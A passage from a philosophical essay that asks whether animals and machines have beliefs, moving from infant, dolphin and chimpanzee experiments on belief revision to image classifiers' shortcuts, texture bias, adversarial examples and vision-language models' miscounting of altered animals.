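Davidson may have meant that having the concept of belief requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks his remarks about surprise point to this weaker meaning, and answers them with experiments that the psychologist Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys can be surprised without language, and so have the concept of belief in this weak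 sense.

Longer looking isn't enough to support that conclusion. It suggests that the infant expected something else, but an expectation can fail without the infant noticing that it was false. Roskies suggests that an infant grasps the difference between belief and reality if it gives priority to what it sees over what it had imagined. But the error-correcting rule that Soto and Wasserman used for pigeons also gives priority to the food that arrives over the food it predicted, and we wouldn't say that such a simple calculation has the concept of belief. Davidson could therefore reply that the infants reacted to a mismatch without noticing that they had been mistaken.

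Roskies also considers whether a believer must be able to attribute mental states to others. Low-ranking primates tend to leave food alone when a dominant male can see it, so even without language they seem to take account of what another animal sees. Taking account of what another animal *believes* is harder. Roskies knew of no compelling evidence that animals do this, and allowed that it might require language. *Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) has since re-examined the evidence and argues that it favors the view that primates do attribute beliefs to others.

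Even if only speakers can think about beliefs, Davidson still has to explain why a creature must think about beliefs to have any. Roskies argues that believing seems to come first, because a creature could hardly have beliefs about its beliefs unless it could already believe things. Davidson held that the two abilities come together. That may be true, but the coin example was supposed to establish it, so he can't simply assume it.

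### Detecting one's own mistakes

In 1999 Colin Allen proposed a test that an animal without language could pass. We may reasonably credit an animal with the concept of a tree, he suggested, if it

- systematically tells some trees from some things that are not trees,
- can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and
- can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those mistakes.

Allen argued that an animal with these abilities must have an internal standard, a representation of the world that does not depend on what it perceives at that moment. Suppose a monkey mistakes a distant bush for a tree. If it can rely only on how the bush looks now, it cannot detect its mistake. It also needs some idea of trees to compare with what it sees. Allen thought that such a representation should be called a "concept".

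But an animal can also learn from what happens next, as a pigeon does when pecking at a picture of celery brings no food. If this counts as detecting a mistake, the error-correcting rule passes Allen's test without any separate idea of a tree, because the missing food alone reveals the mistake. If it doesn't count, we need a way to tell whether an animal has noticed that it mistook celery for a tree, and not just that no food came.

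Allen offered his test as a way to find empirical evidence of concepts, not as a definition. He compared it to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks, which is good evidence of murder although a person can be a murderer without it. Parellada objects that we know what murder is before we look at any socks, but people disagree about what it would be for an animal to have a concept. Observation can show that an animal has all three abilities, but saying that such an animal has a concept is a proposal about what to count as one.

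This seems right, so no observation of animals can refute Davidson by itself. Parellada still prefers Allen's proposal because it makes better sense of animals such as vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young vervets sometimes call at the wrong animal but improve with time. Yet vervets keep calling long after their companions have seen the predator and escaped, and a mother warns her offspring in the same way whether or not they have seen the danger. Parellada suggests that vervets have beliefs about predators but none about what other vervets believe, a combination that Davidson's argument rules out.

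But vervets are a less clear case of detecting mistakes than Parellada supposes. A young monkey's calls might improve because adults ignore it when it calls at a harmless bird. Being ignored would gradually change its habits even if it never noticed its mistakes.

### A test for a concept of death

Some years earlier, Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser had suggested more direct tests in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991). They distinguished recognising a dead animal from recognising it *as* dead. Harvester ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but they do so in response to chemicals from the decaying body. If an experimenter dabs one of these chemicals, oleic acid, on a living ant, the other ants treat it as a corpse. Ants can therefore pick out their dead under normal conditions without having a concept of death.

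People can change what they accept as evidence of death. For example, they stopped treating a missing pulse as conclusive after cardiopulmonary resuscitation was invented. Allen and Hauser argued that people can make such changes because they represent death separately from its signs. To test whether animals can do the same, Allen and Hauser proposed giving one animal a drug that made it unconscious and weakened its vital signs, then watching how its companions behaved when it seemed to die and revived. The experimenters would later drug the same animal again, and then a different one.

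If the companions reacted the same way each time, they would seem not to distinguish death from its signs. The best evidence that they had a concept of death would be if, after the first revival, they reacted differently to both drugged animals but still reacted normally to one they had seen killed. If they reacted differently only to the animal that had already revived, the result would be ambiguous, because they might have a concept of death and think that animal was faking.

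Their other proposal relied on vervet mothers recognising their infants' distress calls. Experimenters would use a hidden loudspeaker to play the recorded call of an infant that had recently died. A mother who had seen a leopard carry her infant away might look towards the sound as usual, start searching, or continue what she was doing. Allen and Hauser thought continuing as before would be the most revealing response, because a mother who thought her infant was only missing ought to search. It would also be the hardest to interpret, since she might not have heard the call.

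Allen and Hauser presented both as thought experiments and acknowledged that they raised ethical problems. The drug experiment is still a useful model because it tests whether an animal stops trusting a sign once the sign has misled it. Gradual learning is also unlikely to explain such a change, since the companions would have seen only one false death before the second trial.

### Declining to answer

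Refusing to answer might also show that an animal knows it could be wrong. In 1995 the psychologist David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment with a bottlenose dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it escape a difficult trial. The dolphin used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which it found hard to tell from the 2,100-hertz tone. Rhesus monkeys behaved similarly when they had to judge how densely dots filled a box on a screen.

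The dolphin may only have been avoiding sounds it disliked, even though this looks like doubt. It had often been wrong about tones near the boundary, and wrong answers brought no food. It could have learned to press one paddle for high tones, one for low tones and one to get rid of the unpleasant tones in between. Sorting tones into three groups requires no more thought about one's own judgement than sorting them into two.

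Robert Hampton avoided this problem in a 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On most trials, before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could take the test or decline it and get a less attractive food for certain. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, they declined more often. They chose before seeing the test pictures, so they were not avoiding a picture they disliked.

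In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (2023), Melis and Monsó cite Hampton's experiment and one in which rats opted out of difficult tests as evidence that animals are sensitive to what they do and do not know. But they treat this sensitivity as unreflective. A monkey may respond to the absence of a memory without thinking that one of its judgements could be false, much as someone may reach for a map when no route comes to mind.

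Chimpanzees also hedge after they have chosen. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose a cup and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted it more often when they could not see where the food went. The experimenters found the same effect when they always blocked the view and varied the number of places where the food could be. When the chimpanzees got information about the cup they had not chosen, they adjusted their choices to fit it.

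### Five experiments with hidden food

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

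In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that the food was in one box and made a choice, then got a clue favouring the other box and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook the box, and the strong clue was a view into the box through a glass pane. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind the box, and the strong clue was the rattling of a capsule filled with peanuts. Some trials ended after the first choice, and the chimpanzee got whatever was in that box, so it couldn't tell in advance which choice would count.

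*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, reports that in both experiments the 15 chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when the weak clue came first than when the strong clue did. Nautilus reports that chimpanzees made the rational choice two or three times as often as the irrational one. In *The evolution of rationality*, Jan Engelmann, a psychologist on the team, said that the chimpanzees followed the evidence about 80% of the time, a slightly higher figure, and that about 18 of 20 followed the expected pattern.

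Rattling was the weak clue in the first experiment and the strong clue in the second. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees weigh clues against each other instead of giving each type a fixed value. This is plausible, but the experimenters shook a piece of wood in the first experiment and peanuts in the second, so the two noises may not have been equally convincing.

The team compared the choices with a formal model of how a rational chooser should revise its beliefs. An example with invented numbers shows how such a model works for the clues in the second experiment. The chooser begins with odds of 1 to 1 that the food is in box A and not box B. After each clue, it updates the odds:

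new odds = old odds × P(clue, if the food is in A) / P(clue, if the food is in B)

Suppose the rattling from A is six times as likely if the food is in A, and the traces behind B are twice as likely if it is in B. The rattling then multiplies the odds that the food is in A by 6, and the traces halve them.

| Order of clues | Odds on A after one clue | Odds on A after both | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
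| Traces at B, then rattling from A | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 6 = 3 | B, then A |
| Rattling from A, then traces at B | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6 × 1/2 = 3 | A, then A |

The odds end at 3 to 1 in either order, a 75% chance that the food is in A. A rational chooser therefore changes its mind only if the weaker clue comes first. A chimpanzee that always stuck with its first choice would never switch, and one that always followed the latest clue would switch in both orders. According to Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking*, the researchers used computer models to check that the chimpanzees' choices matched a rational strategy.

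A chimpanzee could still succeed by just going to the box with the more exciting clue. *The evolution of rationality* cites earlier research in which researchers shook two boxes and chimpanzees almost always chose the one that rattled. The third experiment added a box with no clue in its favour. The experimenters then took away the box with the strong clue, and most chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none. They had evidently remembered the weak clue after getting a better one.

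In the fourth experiment, some second clues only repeated what the chimpanzees already knew, as when the experimenter shook the same box again. Others gave new information, as when the experimenter dropped a second piece of food into the box. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice after a new clue, so they were not just counting clues. But a box that might hold two pieces of food is also more attractive than a box that might hold one, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the other experiments that the chimpanzees were weighing information.

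### Evidence about the evidence

Evidence can count against a belief in two ways. Suppose a friend says your train is cancelled. If you see the train pull in, you have direct evidence that your friend was wrong. If you instead learn that your friend was reading yesterday's notices, you lose your reason to think the train is cancelled but gain no reason to think it is running. Philosophers call this second kind of evidence an undermining defeater. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to such evidence requires reflection, because you have to identify something as evidence and judge that it may be misleading. They think an animal could do this without language or thoughts about its own thoughts.

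The fifth experiment tested 22 chimpanzees with defeaters of this kind. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which explained away what the chimpanzee had seen, or a fully transparent screen, which did not. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

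The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf. The effect was about the same for sights and sounds. Engelmann told 404 Media that this was the most surprising result and that "no one really believed that they would do it".

A box with a stone in it rattles whether or not it also contains food, so in the calculation above the rattling should now multiply the odds on A by 1 instead of 6. That leaves only the traces at B as evidence, and the odds on A fall from 3 to 1/2. The chooser switches to B although it has learned nothing new about B.

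The calculation assumes that the stone matters only because it could explain the rattling. Niederl and Virányi (2026) dispute this in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, arguing that the new evidence overrode the chimpanzees' earlier evidence instead of undermining it. If a chimpanzee expects each box to contain one thing, finding a stone in A also gives it a direct reason to think that the food is not there.

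The comparison with the leaf partly answers this objection. A leaf isn't food either, so a chimpanzee that merely reacted to finding the wrong thing in the box should have switched as often after seeing the leaf as after seeing the stone. The stone seems to have mattered because it could have caused the noise. But the chimpanzee may have reasoned only about the box, concluding that the stone had made the rattle and so there might be no food. That is impressive causal reasoning, but it doesn't involve thinking about evidence or belief.

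Engelmann (2025) wrote that the chimpanzees represent the "evidential relation", which he described as the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. If the relation is only causal, a chimpanzee can represent it by thinking about stones and noises. To reflect in Melis and Monsó's sense, it would also have to think of the noise as a reason to expect food.

Niederl and Virányi worry more broadly that animals that seem to recognise an unreliable source of evidence may only have acquired a simple aversion to it through repeated disappointment. In a 2015 experiment, dogs stopped following the pointing of a person who had sometimes pointed to an empty container, but they followed a new person's pointing. The dogs may have judged that the first person was unreliable, or they may just have lost the association between that person's pointing and food. This worry applies less to the defeaters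 in the chimpanzee experiment, because the stone could change a choice within a single trial.

One proposed experiment would teach an animal three facts separately: that two tunnels lead to food, that one is opaque and the other transparent, and that a competitor may take the food. The opaque tunnel is no better than the transparent one unless a competitor is watching. An animal that preferred the opaque tunnel the first time it had to choose with a competitor present could not have learned that preference from earlier failures with the transparent one. This would be good evidence that one fact can change how much another matters to an animal, but it would not show whether the animal understands that a belief can be false.

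### Revising a belief and knowing that it was false

A creature can revise a belief without noticing that the belief was wrong. When the odds on A fall from 3 to 1/2, the chooser switches to B, but the calculation doesn't involve judging the earlier odds to be a mistake. A program could get the same result by storing the clues but not its earlier conclusions. A changed choice is therefore not enough to show that a chimpanzee knows it was wrong, and the same is true of a language model that takes back an answer.

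*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* comes somewhat closer, with an experiment on what apes do when two views of the same food conflict. Apes chose between two boxes after seeing a piece of food through a window in each. The experimenters then turned the boxes to reveal other windows, some with lenses that made the food look larger or smaller. When the new view conflicted with the old one, the apes were more likely to peer in from above before making their final choice. They looked first into the box their earlier belief favored. If the new view had replaced the old one, they would have had little reason to start there.

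These apes took no notice when a partner disagreed with them by pointing to the other box. According to the 2026 talk abstract, however, chimpanzees take account of whether a competitor's choice is based on evidence, even if they cannot see the evidence themselves. They changed their choice more often when the competitor had evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round. The result was only just statistically significant, but it is relevant to Davidson's idea that creatures learn about error from each other, because the chimpanzees seem to have treated the competitor as better informed without either animal using language.

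An ape could still do all this by thinking only about the food. "The food may not be there" and "what I believed may be false" lead to the same search, but only the second is a thought about a belief. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, agrees that the chimpanzees seem to reflect, but he told Scientific American that he was agnostic about what they reflect on (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*).

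Experimenters could try to separate these thoughts by comparing a chimpanzee that was wrong with one whose belief went out of date. Suppose a chimpanzee sees what looks like an apple in box A. On some days the experimenter moves the apple to B in full view, and on others reveals that it was only a picture. The chimpanzee should switch to B in both cases, but it was wrong about A only when it saw a picture. If it examined the next apple more carefully only after being shown a picture, its mistake would have changed what it accepts as evidence, as Allen and Hauser hoped to see after a false death. Davidson might say that the chimpanzee had only learned to be careful with pictures. It would at least have treated being misled differently from seeing the world change, which the calculation with odds does not do.

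If Davidson demanded more than this, he would have to say whether young children have beliefs. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that five-year-olds, like the apes, looked again when the two views of the boxes conflicted, but three-year-olds did not. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, two-year-olds, dogs and pigs watched one person who always indicated where a reward was and another who was wrong half the time. None of the groups responded selectively to the unreliable person. Yet a three-year-old who says the ball is under the bed, and sees no need to check, surely believes it is there.

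## Image classifiers and the cues they use

A chimpanzee that has chosen a rattling box may give up its choice if it finds a stone inside, because the stone could have made the noise. An image classifier can't check its answer this way. It receives a picture and produces a label, and it learns nothing from the result unless someone trains it again. But classifiers can sort photographs into a thousand categories, many more than anyone has taught a pigeon, so they are a good test of what accurate sorting can show by itself.

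### How a classifier learns

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Many classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers from one small patch by a set of weights and adds up the results. A unit with suitable weights responds strongly to an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones in the same way, so their units can respond to corners, fur or wheels. The last layer gives every category a score.

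The weights start out random, and a training program then repeats these steps for a very large number of photographs:

1. It runs a photograph that someone has labelled through the network to get the scores.
2. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It subtracts each probability from the right answer, which is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others.
4. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces these errors.

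Suppose a photograph of a cow gets a score of 2 for "horse", 1 for "cow" and 0.1 for "car". The usual formula turns these into probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The correct values are 0, 1 and 0, so the errors are −0.66, +0.76 and −0.10. The program strengthens the links from active units to "cow" and weakens their links to "horse" and, slightly, to "car". In the last layer, this is much the same error correction as in the pigeon models. The program also works backwards through the earlier layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors.

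Success on held-back photographs, like success in an animal's transfer test, shows that the network has not just memorised its examples. But these photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs. If an irrelevant detail often appears with horses in the training photographs, it will probably appear with horses in the held-back ones too, and a network that relies on it will pass the test. Such a detail is a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training and fails when conditions change. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats reliance on shortcuts as the machine version of what Clever Hans did.

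### Source tags on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier that uses statistics about small patches of a picture. Both did very well on held-back pictures. To see what each classifier was using, they divided its score for "horse" among the pixels, so that the shares added up to the score.

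The neural network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often came mainly from the lower left corner, where a small text tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the experimenters cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

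The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the pictures. It accepted only square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the pixel maps, and found it only with a program that sorted the maps into groups. The same program showed that the older classifier used different cues to label pictures "horse", including a horse and rider in some pictures, a tag in others, and wooden hurdles in others. High accuracy on "horse" therefore did not show that the classifier was tracking any one thing.

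### Texture and shape

A network that uses the horse itself may still not use the horse's shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks labelled correctly when each appeared alone. Across the experiments, 97 people took part. They saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on a category, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer.

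The score counts only answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) compared people with four neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. The networks mostly answered by texture, which meant labelling the cat an elephant.

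The networks seem to have relied on texture because it was enough for the task they had learned. One network could only add up evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, which are too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses, from a thousand possible labels, still included the right one for 70% of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 81% for shape on the conflicting pictures, so the network's design had not prevented it from using shape.

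Standard networks still mostly follow texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that they typically do so on 70–80% of such pictures, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found the same preference. New training methods have made networks rely more on shape. One uses guidance from language, and another, described in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), is modelled on how infants' vision develops.

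It is less clear what the shape-bias score measures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Many of the original pictures are also hard for people to make out. When 88 people named what they saw, their agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.80 for a new set of textures that Kim and colleagues made.

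*Visual Anagrams* reports that blanking out the conflicting texture around the object raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining on repainted pictures did. The retrained networks may therefore have learned, in part, to ignore backgrounds. A network that answers by texture may also still carry information about shape, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes. The experiment shows which cue determines the answer when two conflict, but the other cue may still affect answers on ordinary photographs.

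### Pictures that look unchanged

In 2013 and 2014, researchers reported that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. A simplified classifier shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, sums the results to get a score, and labels the picture "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A photograph of a dog scores 0.6. If we change each pixel's brightness by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.4, and the classifier labels the photograph "cat".

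In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks misclassify these pictures because they rely on real regularities that people don't see. Many researchers had regarded the pictures as exposing a flaw in the networks. The paper defines a feature as any property of a picture that can be expressed as a number, such as how furry it looks. With the label y written as +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over all pictures x is above zero, which means the feature tends to go with the right label. It is *robustly* useful if this average stays above zero even when someone makes the worst small change allowed to each picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

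They tested this by training networks on pictures that seemed to have the wrong labels. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other, they gave all pictures from the same original category the same new label, so all dogs might become "cat" and all cats "ship".

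| Training pictures | Right on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 | Right on ordinary pictures from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. If the network in the last row had learned what people see in the altered pictures, it would have labelled every ordinary dog a cat and got almost everything wrong. Its success must have come from the faint patterns that the alterations added, which evidently also occur in pictures of real cats and ships.

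Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that others had constructed altered pictures from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. The argument therefore holds for only some mislabelled pictures.

### Mistake or different classification?

In cases where Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that labels an altered picture of a dog "cat" may not be making a mistake, because the picture contains a pattern that usually goes with cats and the network has detected it. A hunter who shoots at a decoy also detects the shape of a duck, but wrongly takes the decoy to be a duck. The network has made a similar mistake only if it took the picture to show a cat.

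The label "cat" does not show that a classifier has the concept of a cat. In an ordinary classifier, the categories are numbered outputs that people name. If the engineers had named one "has pattern 4" instead of "cat", training would have produced the same weights, and a dog image altered to trigger that output would have counted as correctly classified.

The cats and the pattern appeared together in the training pictures, so the training history alone doesn't settle which was the target when a picture contains only one of them. A natural reply is that training sets a standard, because people gave the label to cats and not to patterns. Dretske and Millikan gave this kind of answer for animals, but it leaves the same ambiguity here as it did for the octopus.

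*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to a strange or altered image. For most of the images, their guesses were well above chance. So people can apparently detect some of the cues the machines use, even if they would not rely on those cues themselves. Buckner argues that we need a theory of artifacts to say which predictive patterns belong to the things in a picture and which are by-products of something else. The blue padding on the aeroplane pictures is easy to dismiss as a by-product, but a faint pattern that comes from the fur of cats is much harder to dismiss.

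### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Many recent systems are vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Researchers now test them with altered pictures of familiar objects. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. Their average accuracy fell to 17.05% on the altered ones, and to 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the familiar version.

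*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5, which gave the usual number for 84.5% of altered counting pictures. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. They mostly kept the numbers small so that counting would be easy.

| Test | Who answered | Right on ordinary pictures | Right on altered pictures |
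|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.05% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, including Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | people | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The pictures differ from test to test, so the higher figure for the 16 models is not an exact measure of progress. There seems to have been some progress, since larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family. The experimenters also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test, so the results probably understate what current models can do. But turning it on for four models added only about four percentage points. Sonnet 5 did best on the ordinary pictures, with 96.9% right, and got 47.5% of the altered ones right.

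When the 16 models were wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, which poor counting would not explain. Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the parrot's appearance seems to prompt the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted helped the models a little, as did warning them that some pictures might be altered. The warning made no real difference to people.

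Models still struggle to count large numbers of objects, even when no familiar answer interferes. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro counted exactly right in 75% of pictures with the fewest objects and 20% of those with the most. Models do better at judging depth, though conflicting cues still mislead them. In *CueClash* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the spatial arrangement of objects correctly 96.3% of the time when the picture's flat layout suggested the right answer, and 75% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Its accuracy on the conflicting pictures rose to 87.3% when its instructions gave the exact thresholds for each answer, so some of its apparent errors came from using different thresholds from the experimenters.

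The altered animals also show that a model can carry information it does not use. Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of a network's internal activity, on the image networks inside vision-language models. The probe identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. The image networks had therefore encoded the extra leg, but it rarely affected the models' answers, much as overtrained rats still knew about their food when this knowledge no longer affected their pressing.

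### Dretske on detecting and believing

It would be odd to say that such a model believes the dog has five legs because a probe can find the number inside it. Dretske had given a general reason against this long before anyone built one. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, but P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

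where *k* is what the receiver already knows. A working fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank. Thermometers and voltmeters carry information in the same sense, and nobody supposes that they believe anything.

Dretske identified several ways in which a belief differs from a gauge reading. Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, whereas a belief can. A signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, but a person can believe that it is square without thinking of it as a rectangle. A belief also leaves things out. If you glance round a room with 28 people in it, you may see all 28 without believing that there are 28, because you have not extracted the number from the rest of what you saw. The model shown the five-legged dog can be described the same way, as not having extracted the number of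 legs from the rest of the image.

Dretske therefore held that a computer that only passed on all the information it received would recognise nothing, and would be "merely a sophisticated transducer". To recognise the letter A, it must discard the size, colour and angle of each A and produce the same internal state for all of them. Learning makes error possible, because it gives internal states functions they can fail to perform, as with the octopus's state for Vs. Dretske counted such a failure as a false belief.

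An image classifier comes closer to meeting Dretske's conditions than a thermometer does, because it discards much of its input and training gives its internal states their roles. Dretske's account also suggests how to understand the classifier that relied on source tags. He held that a mere coincidence carries no information. If my phone happens to ring whenever yours does, its ringing carries no information about yours. Tags have no lawful connection with horses, so a state that responds to tags carries information only about tags. On this reading, the classifier correctly detected the tag on the Ferrari picture and misrepresented nothing, although its output was useless for finding horses.

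That answer depends on what we treat as fixed. Dretske allowed that information always depends on background conditions we take to be stable, and that the choice of these conditions is somewhat arbitrary. If we assume that all pictures come from this collection, a tag may be an excellent sign of a horse. On the account, classifying the tagged Ferrari as a horse is then a misrepresentation after all.

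Dretske also described beliefs as combining with desires, purposes and fears to guide behaviour. A rat's knowledge of what a lever brings meets that condition because, together with the rat's desire for food, it affects what the rat does. A classifier has no desires for its output to combine with. This seems a better reason to deny it beliefs than an inability to learn or discard detail, since it plainly does both.

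### Buckner on abstraction

Empiricist philosophers, who held that our ideas come from experience, thought that we also discard detail when we form general ideas. John Locke held that we get the idea of a triangle by leaving out what is peculiar to particular triangles. George Berkeley objected that he could not form an idea of a triangle that was neither equilateral nor scalene. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks show how a mind could form general ideas in the way Locke described, through a process Buckner calls transformational abstraction.

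The network transforms each picture, layer by layer, so that the differences that don't matter have less and less effect. It can do this without producing an image of a triangle with no particular shape. One common step is pooling. Suppose four neighbouring units respond to an upright edge with strengths of 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. A pooling unit that keeps only the largest passes on 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the strengths become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the pooling unit still passes on 0.9. After many such steps, photographs of a chair from different angles can produce similar activity, although their pixels have little in common.

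Buckner later expanded the case into a book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary, the book's two main claims are that suitable deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal abilities, and that those networks conform fairly closely to what historical empiricists proposed about the mind.

This answers Berkeley, because it describes a mechanism that treats varied triangles alike without an impossible picture of one. It answers Edmund Husserl less well. He objected to the empiricists that we must already grasp the respect in which things are similar before we can form a general idea from them. A classifier doesn't need to grasp this beforehand, because its trainers' labels determine which similarities improve its score in training. But the labels determine them only roughly, as the cat with an elephant's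 skin shows. ResNet-50 had learned to ignore many differences between cats, but it relied largely on their fur to recognize them.

Abstraction of this kind could still be part of having a concept. Pigeons probably do something similar when they sort trees, and people may too. But it provides a way to respond in the same way to varied things, an ability Davidson had already granted to creatures he thought had no concepts.

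### What unusual errors reveal

Horses and source tags normally appear together in one collection of photographs, and a cat's shape and texture appear together nearly everywhere. When two cues appear together, accuracy can't show which one a classifier is using. An error on a picture that separates them often can, which is why the error on one picture of a Ferrari with a source tag was more informative than thousands of correct answers.

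Strange errors do not show that nothing in the machine judges. A creature that judged animals by their skin would sincerely take the cat for an elephant, and would be wrong. People also sometimes see what they expect, as when they miss a misprint, and nobody infers that they were not judging. More humanlike errors would not show that a machine judges, either. Repainted photographs brought ResNet-50's answers much closer to people's, but they only changed which property it used.

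How a system responds after a cue has misled it would be more relevant to Davidson's question, as it was with the chimpanzees. A classifier that has finished training will keep labelling tagged cars as horses, no matter how many it is given, until someone notices the tags and retrains it.

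## Language models that define concepts and apply them

An image classifier can label a picture "cat", but it can't define a cat or draw any conclusion from the label. A language model can do both, and can explain that a cat is a mammal and not a dog. On Brandom's inferential account, this ability is much of what his imagined parrot lacked.

### Learning from text

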